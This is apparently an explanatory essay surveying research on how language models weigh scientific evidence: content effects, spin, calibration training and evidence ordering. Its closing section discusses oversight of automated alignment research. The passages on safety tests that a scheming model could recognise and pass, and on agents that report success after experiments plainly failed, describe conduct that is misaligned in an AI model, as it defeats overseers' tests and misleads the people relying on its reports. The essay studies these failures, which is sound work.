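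Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same pattern in models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models were especially prone to accept invalid arguments that had believable conclusions. The effect was small for easy inferences, such as concluding from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles, and much larger for syllogisms, which have two premises. If content matters more as the logic gets harder, judgments about theoretical claims should be among the most affected, because several assumptions usually separate such a claim from any result.

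Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured how much a conclusion's plausibility influences judgments of validity in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 68% of those with a true one. The average of these two gaps gives a content effect of 0.35, on a scale from 0 (plausibility has no influence) to 1 (plausibility decides every answer). Asking the model to reason step by step cut the effect to 0.10, and the same request cut it from 0.21 to 0.01 for the newer Qwen3-14B.

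They also looked for the cause inside the models. For each model, they averaged the difference between its internal activity when it judged an argument valid and when it judged one invalid. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents validity. They found a direction for truth the same way, using the model's judgments of single statements. The two directions overlapped substantially, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Pushing a model's activity along the truth direction could change its verdict on validity.

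Step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors but not this overlap, so it seems to let the model work around the confusion without removing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training text, where valid arguments mostly have true premises, but they did not test this.

Reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often show the same bias, giving seemingly logical arguments for the plausible conclusion. Both main models in the laboratory experiment reasoned before answering, and Opus 5 still answered according to the biology.

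It may be safer to have a separate program check the logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on content effects, used a model with only four billion parameters. By itself, the model reasoned poorly and showed a strong content effect, but it became useful when it only had to translate each argument into formulas for a program to check. This works for syllogisms because all their premises are explicit. The laboratory experiment shows how much can go wrong when a model must first extract the premises from prose.

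Expectations can also come from the model's own earlier answers. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models general rules about things with made-up names, so that nothing learned in training could help, and then revealed more facts one at a time. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their previous answer more accurately than facts that overturned it. Several correctly identified that a new fact weakened the hypothesis but failed to change their conclusion.

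Something similar may happen in actual research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have models do research autonomously, in which models kept reporting success when their experiments had plainly failed. The paper attributes this to training that rewards models for being agreeable. Attachment to an earlier answer could also explain it, and four attempts are too few to show which explanation is right.

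### Spin

Medical papers often contain spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Spin is most common when a trial has found no significant benefit. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on 22 models, using 30 abstracts that contained spin. All the abstracts reported cancer trials with null results on their primary outcomes. Researchers in an earlier study had written a neutral version of each abstract and replaced the names of the treatments with labels such as "treatment A".

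In one of these trials, the treatments did not differ significantly in how long patients went before their breast cancer progressed (p = 0.43). The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" its comparator, which a non-significant difference does not establish. The neutral version concluded that treatment A was "not more effective".

The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average they scored the spun version 3.38 points higher, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians and cancer researchers who had answered the same question in the earlier study. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the experts, including those that could recognise it when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly said whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time.

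Part of this gap comes from the choice of which results to report, which is a form of spin separate from wording. One trial tested whether an additional technique helped doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. The spun abstract reported a significant result for women with mildly abnormal test results, while the neutral one reported the overall result, which was not significant. GPT-4o Mini scored the spun abstract 7 and the neutral one 3. Someone who reads only the spun version has more favourable data and should be somewhat more hopeful. An expert would also notice that the overall result is missing and guess why, which may be one reason the experts moved less.

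Asking the models to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The gap there was smaller, at 1.99 points, and checking for spin first helped less. Both tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models do very well on a related test. Windisch also edited the abstracts of the 250 cancer trials so that successful trials appeared to have failed and failed ones to have succeeded. All three models gave the answer the altered text supported 96% to 99% of the time. Adding the original paper's identifying code, which might have led a model to recall the true result, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by one percentage point and did not change GPT-5.2's.

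This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the view. When an abstract plainly states whether the trial met its endpoint, current models follow the statement, even when they may have memorized a different result. This does not show that spin doesn't mislead them, because spun abstracts avoid such plain statements. A narrower version of the view is more convincing, that models rely on expectation more than evidence when they have to work out what the result is or which results belong together. The laboratory experiment is consistent with this, because Opus 5 rarely made mistakes when it was given the constraints directly.

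### When background knowledge should count

Models can also rely on expectation too little. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, a household object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as they had for the real treatment. One rationalised a SIM card as some kind of flat, "possibly absorbable" material. When the prompt urged scepticism, each model answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the absurd treatments than for the real ones.

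Critics can fairly fault models both for following expectation and for ignoring it, because the two complaints concern different questions. The likelihood ratio measures what a result shows. What to believe afterwards also depends on the prior, which is how probable the claim was before the result.

Suppose a trial reports that toasters lower blood pressure. If they did, a trial would report it 80% of the time, and if they didn't, chance, error or fraud would still produce such a report 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the report supports the claim considerably. But if the claim's probability was one in a million before the trial, it is now only about 16 in a million. A good answer includes both the trial's finding and the fact that toasters almost certainly don't lower blood pressure. The models that Mo and colleagues tested gave only the finding. That was defensible, because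 the questions typically began "Given these studies", but a patient would also need to know that the claim is almost certainly false.

Background knowledge can legitimately affect the likelihood ratio too. If a laboratory has a record of contaminated samples, false positives are more likely and its results deserve less weight. This is a specific reason that others can check. But a reader who marks a study down as unreliable only because its result is surprising counts the surprise twice, since the prior already accounts for it.

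Opus 5's answers in the laboratory experiment look more reasonable given this. If a laboratory's records show many well-known effects in reverse, that is a good reason to think someone flipped them. The rival answer fits expected biology in at least 15 more reports, or about seven more experiments. If such expectations are right nine times in ten, independently of one another, the odds favour the rival by 9⁷ to 1, or nearly five million to one. With odds like these, a scientist would normally accept the rival even though it breaks one more constraint.

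The prompt excludes the rival because it allows for only one inconsistent comparison, and the rival breaks two constraints. Opus 5 therefore broke the rules of the puzzle, but its answer might have been the better one if the same records had come from real laboratories. Zeevi and colleagues do not assume that following the constraints is more scientifically correct.

The prior distorts conclusions most when people combine a model's verdicts. The essay *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* illustrates the problem with two people who both think there is an 80% chance that a coin is fair, and who know that an unfair one would land heads 75% of the time. If each flips it five times and gets four heads, each should now put the chance that it is fair at 61%. If they share only these figures, they will agree on 61%, even though their combined eight heads in ten flips should lower the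 chance to 38%.

A model that reads papers one at a time can make the same mistake on a larger scale. For example, a surprising theory might start with a probability of 20%, and ten independent papers might each double the odds in its favour. If the model judges each paper from that same starting point, it arrives at 33% every time and calls the theory "probably false". Together, the papers raise the odds to 256 to 1 in favour of the theory.

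A model's expectations may also be wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested how well models predict the findings of policy studies without seeing them. They were right 80% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time about fining parents who collect their children late from daycare, which made lateness more common in a well-known study. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on counterintuitive cases than on others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models may expect positive results too often because they learn from journals that favour them, and proposes experiments to test this.

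If a model bases its verdict on its prior, the user will miss unexpected findings, which are the most useful ones a study can produce. They can guard against this by asking for the model's probability before and after it reads the result, as Igoe and colleagues do.

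## The view that weighing evidence is a skill that training can supply

A third view is that models often weigh evidence badly because of a gap in their training. On this view, models have already learned a good deal about which results matter to which hypotheses, but they lack practice in turning that knowledge into probabilities and changing those probabilities by the right amount, which training on hypotheses with known outcomes can provide.

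Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for science, made the case for this view in October 2026. Edison's system Kosmos analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports. They found 85.5% of the statements from data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. Edison therefore has a practical reason to work on this problem, as well as an interest in showing that training can solve it. It has released its data, code and trained models, so others can check the results.

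### How the test works

The benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses for training, divided equally among three areas of biology, and another 6,000 for testing. Each hypothesis predicts one measurement that researchers have already made.

| Area | Typical hypothesis | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Drug response | Drug D raises the activity of gene G in cell line C | Activity changes in the claimed direction by a factor of more than 1.4, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 |
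| CRISPR screens | Cancer cells of line C need gene G to grow | Disabling the gene slows growth beyond a set threshold, and the screen gives at least a 50% probability that the cells depend on it |
| Genetic association | Genetic variant S raises trait T | A study finds the association in the claimed direction, with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

These screens use CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to disable one gene at a time. Some hypotheses about drugs and genetic variants predict a decrease instead of an increase.

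The model estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true from up to 16 results, which never include the measurement that decides the hypothesis. The task is therefore closer to forecasting than to checking a claim against an abstract. On 768 of the test hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues tracked how the estimate changed as the evidence grew from no results to all 16.

Bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For drug response, the order from most to least relevant is the same drug's effect on the same gene in another cell line, the effects of drugs that work in the same way, the effects of other drugs in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effect across the whole genome, and unrelated experiments. Some sets of evidence contain several conclusive results and others almost none, so a good reader should be confident about some hypotheses and unsure about others.

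### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The trained models, called Ibis0, all started from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table compares their average scores across the three areas with those of the untrained version and two frontier models. Lower Brier scores and higher AUROCs are better.

| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | – | 0.500 |
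| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank true hypotheses above false ones far better than chance. But both get worse Brier scores than they would by always answering 50%, mainly because the probabilities they state are too low.

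To see how much of the problem this explains, Igoe and colleagues rescaled every model's answers by fitting two numbers in each area, one that scales the log odds and one that shifts them. This barely changes the ranking, but it lowers Opus 5's Brier score to 0.200, slightly better than that of the trained model that reasons first. So the frontier models do have useful knowledge that isn't reflected in their stated probabilities, as the third view holds. But rescaling isn't a substitute for training, because it requires known outcomes from the same area.

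The low probabilities may come from assuming the wrong base rate rather than from misjudging the evidence. Half of the test hypotheses are true by design, but only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, and just under 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs show a dependency. If a model's answers reflect a 9% base rate, they will be about 10 decibans too low on a test where half the hypotheses are true. It might answer 20%, for example, where the right answer is about 72%. The results by area fit this explanation, since both frontier models did best on genetics, where the source is a catalogue made up mostly of successful associations. Opus 5's score of 0.202 in that area is better than the score for answering 50% every time.

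However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. Either the base rate is only part of the problem, or the models can't apply the correction even when told to.

### What the training adds

The training rewards a model for honest probabilities. Suppose that, given the evidence, the hypothesis has a chance q of being true and the model answers p. Its expected Brier score is

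q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the model gets its best (lowest) expected score by answering exactly q. If q is 70%, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 50% gives 0.25 and answering 100% gives 0.30. Such a rule is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. A rule that only rewarded being on the right side of 50% would not be strictly proper, because the model would get the same reward for answering 99% as for answering 51%.

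In the two versions of Ibis0 that write out a probability, the model answers each training question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The classifier produces a single number instead of a written answer, and its training uses a different proper scoring rule. Reasoning before answering improved the untrained model but made the trained one slightly worse.

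The same kind of training works outside biology. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, on about 7,000 questions about news events. Its Brier score on 965 new questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165, and its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.751. Three of the authors work at a forecasting company, so they too have an interest in the result. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so the gain doesn't depend on an artificial balance between true and false. As in biology, training improved calibration more than ranking. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to 6.

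It is harder to tell whether Ibis0 has learned to weigh evidence or learned something simpler. On the drug hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on only effect sizes, significance levels and other numbers, with no names of drugs, genes or cell lines. Its Brier score was 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the classifier and 0.223 for Opus 5 after rescaling. The statistical model therefore achieved about two-thirds of the classifier's improvement over a constant 50% without any knowledge of biology.

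In genetics, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and the evidence added only 5 points. Part of the reason may be that people often inherit neighbouring variants together, so a result in the training data can reveal the answer for another variant. For 53% of the genetics test hypotheses, the deciding measurement had appeared in the training data as evidence for a different hypothesis. Removing such cases in all three areas changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so direct memorisation explains little of the result. The CRISPR hypotheses support the third view more clearly, because the classifier started near 50% and the evidence raised its probability for the correct answer by 18 points.

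### Updates point the right way but go too far

A model can reach a good probability for the wrong reasons, so Igoe and colleagues also examined each change in probability. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The genetics data contain no contrary results because the catalogue doesn't record failures to find an association, so this comparison covers only the other two areas.

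The size of the changes is a bigger problem. Igoe and colleagues grouped each model's updates by weight. For each group, they compared the odds that the hypothesis was true with the odds after updates of almost zero, among cases that started from a similar belief. If a model's updates are the right size, an update of 6 decibans should go with odds about four times as high. They summarised the relation as a slope, beta:

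justified weight ≈ beta × the weight the model gave.

A beta of 1 means that a model's updates are the right size on average, a lower beta means that it overreacts, and a higher beta means that it underreacts. Every model overreacted, with betas ranging from 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 to 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that answers directly. Both frontier models fell in between.

For example, suppose the untrained Qwen3 moves from 50% to 80% after reading a result. Its odds have gone from 1 to 4, which is a weight of 6 decibans. At its beta of 0.13, the outcomes justified only 0.8 decibans, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 and gives a probability of about 54.5%. For the same move, the justified probability would be about 64% for the classifier, whose beta is 0.41, and about 77% for the direct Ibis0, whose beta is 0.89. The classifier has the best Brier score but still moves more than twice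 as far as it should.

The models that write out their probabilities give slightly different answers each time, and this noise makes them appear to overreact more than they do. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same question, so noise can't explain its overreaction. Beta leaves out results that don't change a model's answer at all, which make up 68% of the total for the direct Ibis0 and 1% for the classifier. The direct Ibis0 adjusts its answer by about the right amount, but only on the minority of results that change it.

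Overreaction can coexist with the error described by the second view, that models follow expectation more than evidence, though the two seem to conflict. A model can start from a badly wrong expectation and still revise its estimate too much with each new result. For the same reason, the frontier models can overreact even while giving probabilities that are too low.

The models also disagreed with the experts about which evidence deserves the most weight. In genetics, all of them gave too much weight to the same variant's links with other traits, compared with evidence about the same trait from elsewhere in the same gene. On the drug hypotheses, Opus 5 gave too much weight to the genome-wide summary, and all the models gave too little weight to drugs that supposedly work the same way. Training helped, but the correlation between the size of an update and the experts' ranking was still only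 between 0.18 and 0.37 in the direct Ibis0.

The models may be partly right here. In the belumosudil case, the prompt described another drug, artesunate, as having the same mechanism. But the two drugs share only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist", and the data list different targets for them. The reasoning version of Ibis0 flagged the label as doubtful and gave the result little weight, which seems the better judgement. Igoe and colleagues accept that some disagreements may come from flaws in the experts' ranking.

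### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads a fixed set of results shouldn't affect its conclusion. To test this, Igoe and colleagues put one strong result in different positions among nine neutral ones. The classifier's answer was 1.0 deciban higher when the strong result came first than when it came later, enough to turn 50% into about 56%. The untrained Qwen3 had a similar bias of 0.7 decibans. Opus 5 favored later evidence by 0.3 decibans, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference.

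Conflicting evidence caused larger errors. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with a copy whose direction was reversed. A model's weight for the pair should equal the sum of its weights for each result alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.3 decibans and Opus 5 by 1.6, but the classifier was off by 4.2, enough to move a probability from 50% to 72%. The two versions of Ibis0 that write out a probability were off by about 1 deciban, compared with 7.5 for the untrained Qwen3 when it answered directly.

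The classifier is the most accurate forecaster in the study but among the least consistent, while the most consistent forecaster has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50% would get. The classifier is the better choice for getting a single probability for a hypothesis like those in the training data. It would be a worse choice for working through a literature with conflicting findings, because it could reach different conclusions from the same papers depending on how they were arranged.

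### Choosing the next experiment

Better probabilities should also help a scientist decide which experiment to run. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured in bits, from one bit at a belief of 50% to zero at certainty. If an experiment is equally likely to move the belief from 50% to 80% or to 20%, uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. If it can move the belief only to 55% or 45%, the gain is less than 0.01. The expected gain is the average reduction in uncertainty over the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

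Igoe and colleagues gave the models 16 possible experiments for each hypothesis and hid the results. A second trained model generated two hypothetical results for each experiment, one that supported the prediction being tested and one that didn't. The Ibis0 classifier then estimated how much each result would change its belief, and the system picked the experiment with the largest expected gain.

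The first experiment this system chose reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.155 bits. Asking a model to name the most informative experiment gave at most 0.062 bits, and choosing at random gave 0.023. When Igoe and colleagues simply asked the direct Ibis0 to choose, it did no better than the other models, so training alone didn't produce the improvement and the explicit calculation was essential.

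The comparison favours the system in two ways. The classifier that helped choose the experiments also measured how informative they were, and it overreacts, so its uncertainty probably falls too quickly. Igoe and colleagues also didn't use the frontier models' own probabilities in the same calculation, so part of the advantage may come from the method rather than the training. The classifier's final probability for the correct answer is closer to what a scientist cares about, and on that measure the system did only slightly better than asking Opus 5. The system needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief.

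### A new area of biology

If weighing evidence is a general skill, a model that learns it in two areas should also improve in a third. Igoe and colleagues tested this by leaving each area out of the classifier's training in turn. The table gives the Brier score for each area when it was left out.

| Area left out | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
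| Drug response | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| CRISPR screens | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic association | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on the other areas always helped, but in two of the three areas the classifier still did worse than answering 50% every time. The gain came almost entirely from better calibration, meaning how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies. The classifier kept 58% to 86% of the full improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones.

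Even the better calibration may not be a general skill. In each of the three areas, half the hypotheses are true, so the classifier could have carried over that fact alone, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. In a real literature, nobody knows in advance what share of hypotheses is true. EDB-Bio also provides short structured summaries with the relation to the hypothesis already labelled, which real papers don't.

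This is the strongest evidence against the broad form of the third view. Training clearly makes a model's probabilities more useful in an area with plenty of outcomes, but it hasn't yet produced a model that recognises good evidence in a field it wasn't trained on. Igoe and colleagues trained only one family of models, at one size and in three areas, so broader training might do better.

### Forecasting whole discoveries

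*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about a related ability, forecasting. The study used questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when asked which of four approaches would make an advance possible, but 49.1% of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. The other five models did about as well as GPT-5.4 on the date questions.

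Some of this failure may come from the questions. In one example, GPT-5.4 judged it unlikely that researchers would find a specific kind of opioid compound that strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening side effects, because the claim was so narrow. Most narrow claims about the future are false, so this is normally good reasoning, but Wu and colleagues had taken this claim from a published paper, so it was true. GPT-5.4 also got only 50.3% of these questions right for events before its training cutoff, some of which may have been in its training data. The yes-or-no questions therefore seem to miss knowledge the models have.

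The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues call the models overconfident and Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident, but the terms refer to different things. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to each hypothesis in a group, and 40% of them prove true. The model is underconfident about the hypotheses, but it is overconfident in its answer of "no", to which it assigns 90% and which is correct only 60% of the time.

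Giving the models more of the research available at the time improved their forecasts but didn't remove the problem. With the same information, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the questions were about AI research that had already appeared, and people may have had some familiarity with it even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised. The comparison suggests that the questions are answerable, but because GPT-4o is far behind current models, it doesn't show how well today's best models would do.

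### Whether theories have outcomes to train on

The training method needs many known outcomes, which theoretical claims rarely provide. An EDB-Bio hypothesis is about a single measurement, and comparing that measurement with a fixed threshold shows whether the hypothesis is true, but no single measurement can show whether a theory about why a drug raises a gene's activity is true.

The shortage of settled cases is worse for calibration, which can be measured only over many cases, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). To distinguish a forecaster whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% claims come true 60% of the time, you need at least about 80 settled claims at that level alone. Few fields have that many comparable theories with undisputed verdicts, and trustworthy labels are even scarcer in alignment research.

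One way around this problem is to derive predictions from a theory and train a model on whether they come true. To predict new experiments well, the model would have to make good use of whatever separates successful theories from failed ones. It would also learn how probable a result is under different conditions, which is part of the likelihood ratio.

But the label would apply only to the prediction, not to the theory. Suppose a theory is tested with a proxy that may not be valid, and one model assumes the proxy is valid while another allows for doubt. If both predict the measurements equally well, they earn the same reward, even though they should reach different conclusions about the theory. Although training on outcomes corrects errors in prediction, it can't directly correct errors about what a result means.

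Research on AI has plenty of measured outcomes to train on, but it shows the same limit. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would score higher on benchmarks. With a tool for finding papers, the model was right about 64.4% of 45 pairs in language processing and beat groups of five experts. More data of this kind now exists. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) uses 288 ideas with measured results, and *TasteVal* (2026) uses 1,173 experiments. All of this data records how well something scored, but a theory of how models learn has to explain why it scored that way, and two rival explanations can predict the same score.

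Researchers could instead train models in simulated worlds, where they know which theory is true because they wrote the rules. They could then generate as many labels as they needed, including labels for theories. The results on unseen areas of biology give little reason to expect the skill to carry over to real science, but three areas are too few to rule it out.

Researchers can check whether a model changes its mind reasonably even without outcomes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a rational person can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move their belief, because they should already have made any change they could predict. The score measures how well a model's starting belief predicts its later change. At a score of 0.1, a claim that starts 50 points above another will, on average, gain 5 points more as the model reasons.

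He et al. found that models tended to move further towards whatever they already believed, both in forecasting and when predicting which papers a conference would accept. In forecasting, where the outcomes were available, models that scored higher for this tendency also made less accurate forecasts. This makes the test useful for theoretical claims, but it can only reveal a fault, because a model that never changed its mind, whatever the evidence, would get a perfect score of zero.

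## The view that errors on theoretical questions go unseen

The fourth view is that models will misjudge what results mean for a theory, training will leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss, and the finished research will look sound. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, made this argument in May 2026 about research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

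Under a leading proposal, AI agents would take over a growing share of this research, and each generation would help people decide whether the next is safe to use. That decision would rest on an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even assuming that the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

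### From a proxy result to a judgement

Nobody can safely test the alignment of a very capable system directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what a result on the proxy implies about the real system. Research on making AI more capable depends less on such judgements, because a benchmark score is close to what the researchers want to improve, and a bad idea soon shows up as a lower score.

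Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Their argument concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". These include deciding what a proxy result implies and combining many results into a single assessment.

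Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong answer, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn the same mistake. A large enough panel would mostly cancel out independent random mistakes, but not a systematic one like this.

Even work that looks clearly defined involves judgements of this kind. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to put the model in and how to interpret ambiguous responses. Each choice affects the result, and a reviewer may see only the result.

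### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find. One reason is that training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones reviewers don't notice.

Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, 50 each of two kinds, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. The model now makes half as many errors as before, and the number that reviewers miss has fallen only from 50 to 41. But because reviewers now find about 9 errors instead of 50, they may conclude that the model has become more than five times as reliable.

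The argument also has a gap. Selection makes a clean review less reassuring, but it doesn't add errors, and with these numbers it slightly reduces how many survive. AI research would end up worse than human research only if something created errors that are hard to see. Training could do that if a model learns to be persuasive where it can't learn to be right. But people who want to impress reviewers face the same pressure, and plenty of human research is still good.

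The other reasons don't depend on selection. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the experiment is for. Agents may also produce more papers than people can check carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

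### Correct results and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish output-level failures (errors in a single piece of research) from aggregation-level failures (errors in combining several). In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails, and anyone who treated them as independent findings will be far too confident.

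The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. In another example with invented numbers, an aligned model passes each of five safety tests with probability 0.9, and a misaligned model with probability 0.3. The prior probability that the model is aligned is 50%. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so if the tests are independent, five passes have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to 99.6%.

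Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes every model pass all of them. Perhaps any model can recognise the tests and behaves well during them, whatever it would do elsewhere. Then

P(five passes | aligned) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.672

P(five passes | misaligned) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.202

and the ratio is only about 3.3. Five passes now count for little more than one pass did before.

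| Chance of a shared flaw | Likelihood ratio of five passes | Belief that the model is aligned | Remaining chance that it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 48 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 11.7 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes the remaining risk about five times as large. More tests of the same kind won't solve this, because if the chance of the flaw is 20%, a misaligned model has at least a 20% chance of passing them all. An aligned model is therefore at most five times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, however many tests are run. Separate doubts about each proxy, as in the earlier example, do less damage because enough results can still overcome them.

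Belief peaks at 78% after three straight passes and falls to 71% after ten. Even an aligned model should fail about one test in ten, so a long perfect record suggests that the tests are flawed. Four passes and one failure would raise belief to 92%, because a failure rules out that flaw.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased in a way that leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues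 connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted any defendant its judges unanimously found guilty.

The pattern holds only if the flaw makes the evidence useless. Gunn and colleagues note that if a flawed test still carries some information, confidence falls for a while and then recovers as results accumulate. A safety researcher would also have to estimate the chance of a shared flaw. That estimate is a fuzzy judgement, and it affects the conclusion more than the tests do.

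Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be common in AI research, because agents share training data and often weights, their reviewers share biases, and their papers share methods. Some links will be hard to spot, because three papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Two coin tosses and whether they match work the same way, since any two of these facts are independent of each other but together determine the third. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In the experiments by Igoe and colleagues, all the models gave too much weight to the same kind of genetic evidence.

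Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to add up, but someone would have to choose the papers, and an agent could get that wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. These diagrams can help only with dependencies that someone has noticed.

### A more hopeful case

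The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a more optimistic view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He classifies research by how people can evaluate it. In some research, the goal is just to improve a number, such as a model's score at predicting text. Ordinary science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worthwhile or an explanation fits the other data. People have a good record of answering these because they can run new experiments and check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, people can't do either when they need to. They can only think and argue, and often they never agree.

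This distinction depends on how research can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions.

He groups much of alignment research with ordinary science. One study he cites found that models trained to write insecure computer code became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat and vary an experiment like this, and look inside the model, much faster than biologists can experiment on cells. More recent work supports his optimism about this kind of research. In one study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and the agents' best method beat experienced researchers' ideas, though only on proxy measures.

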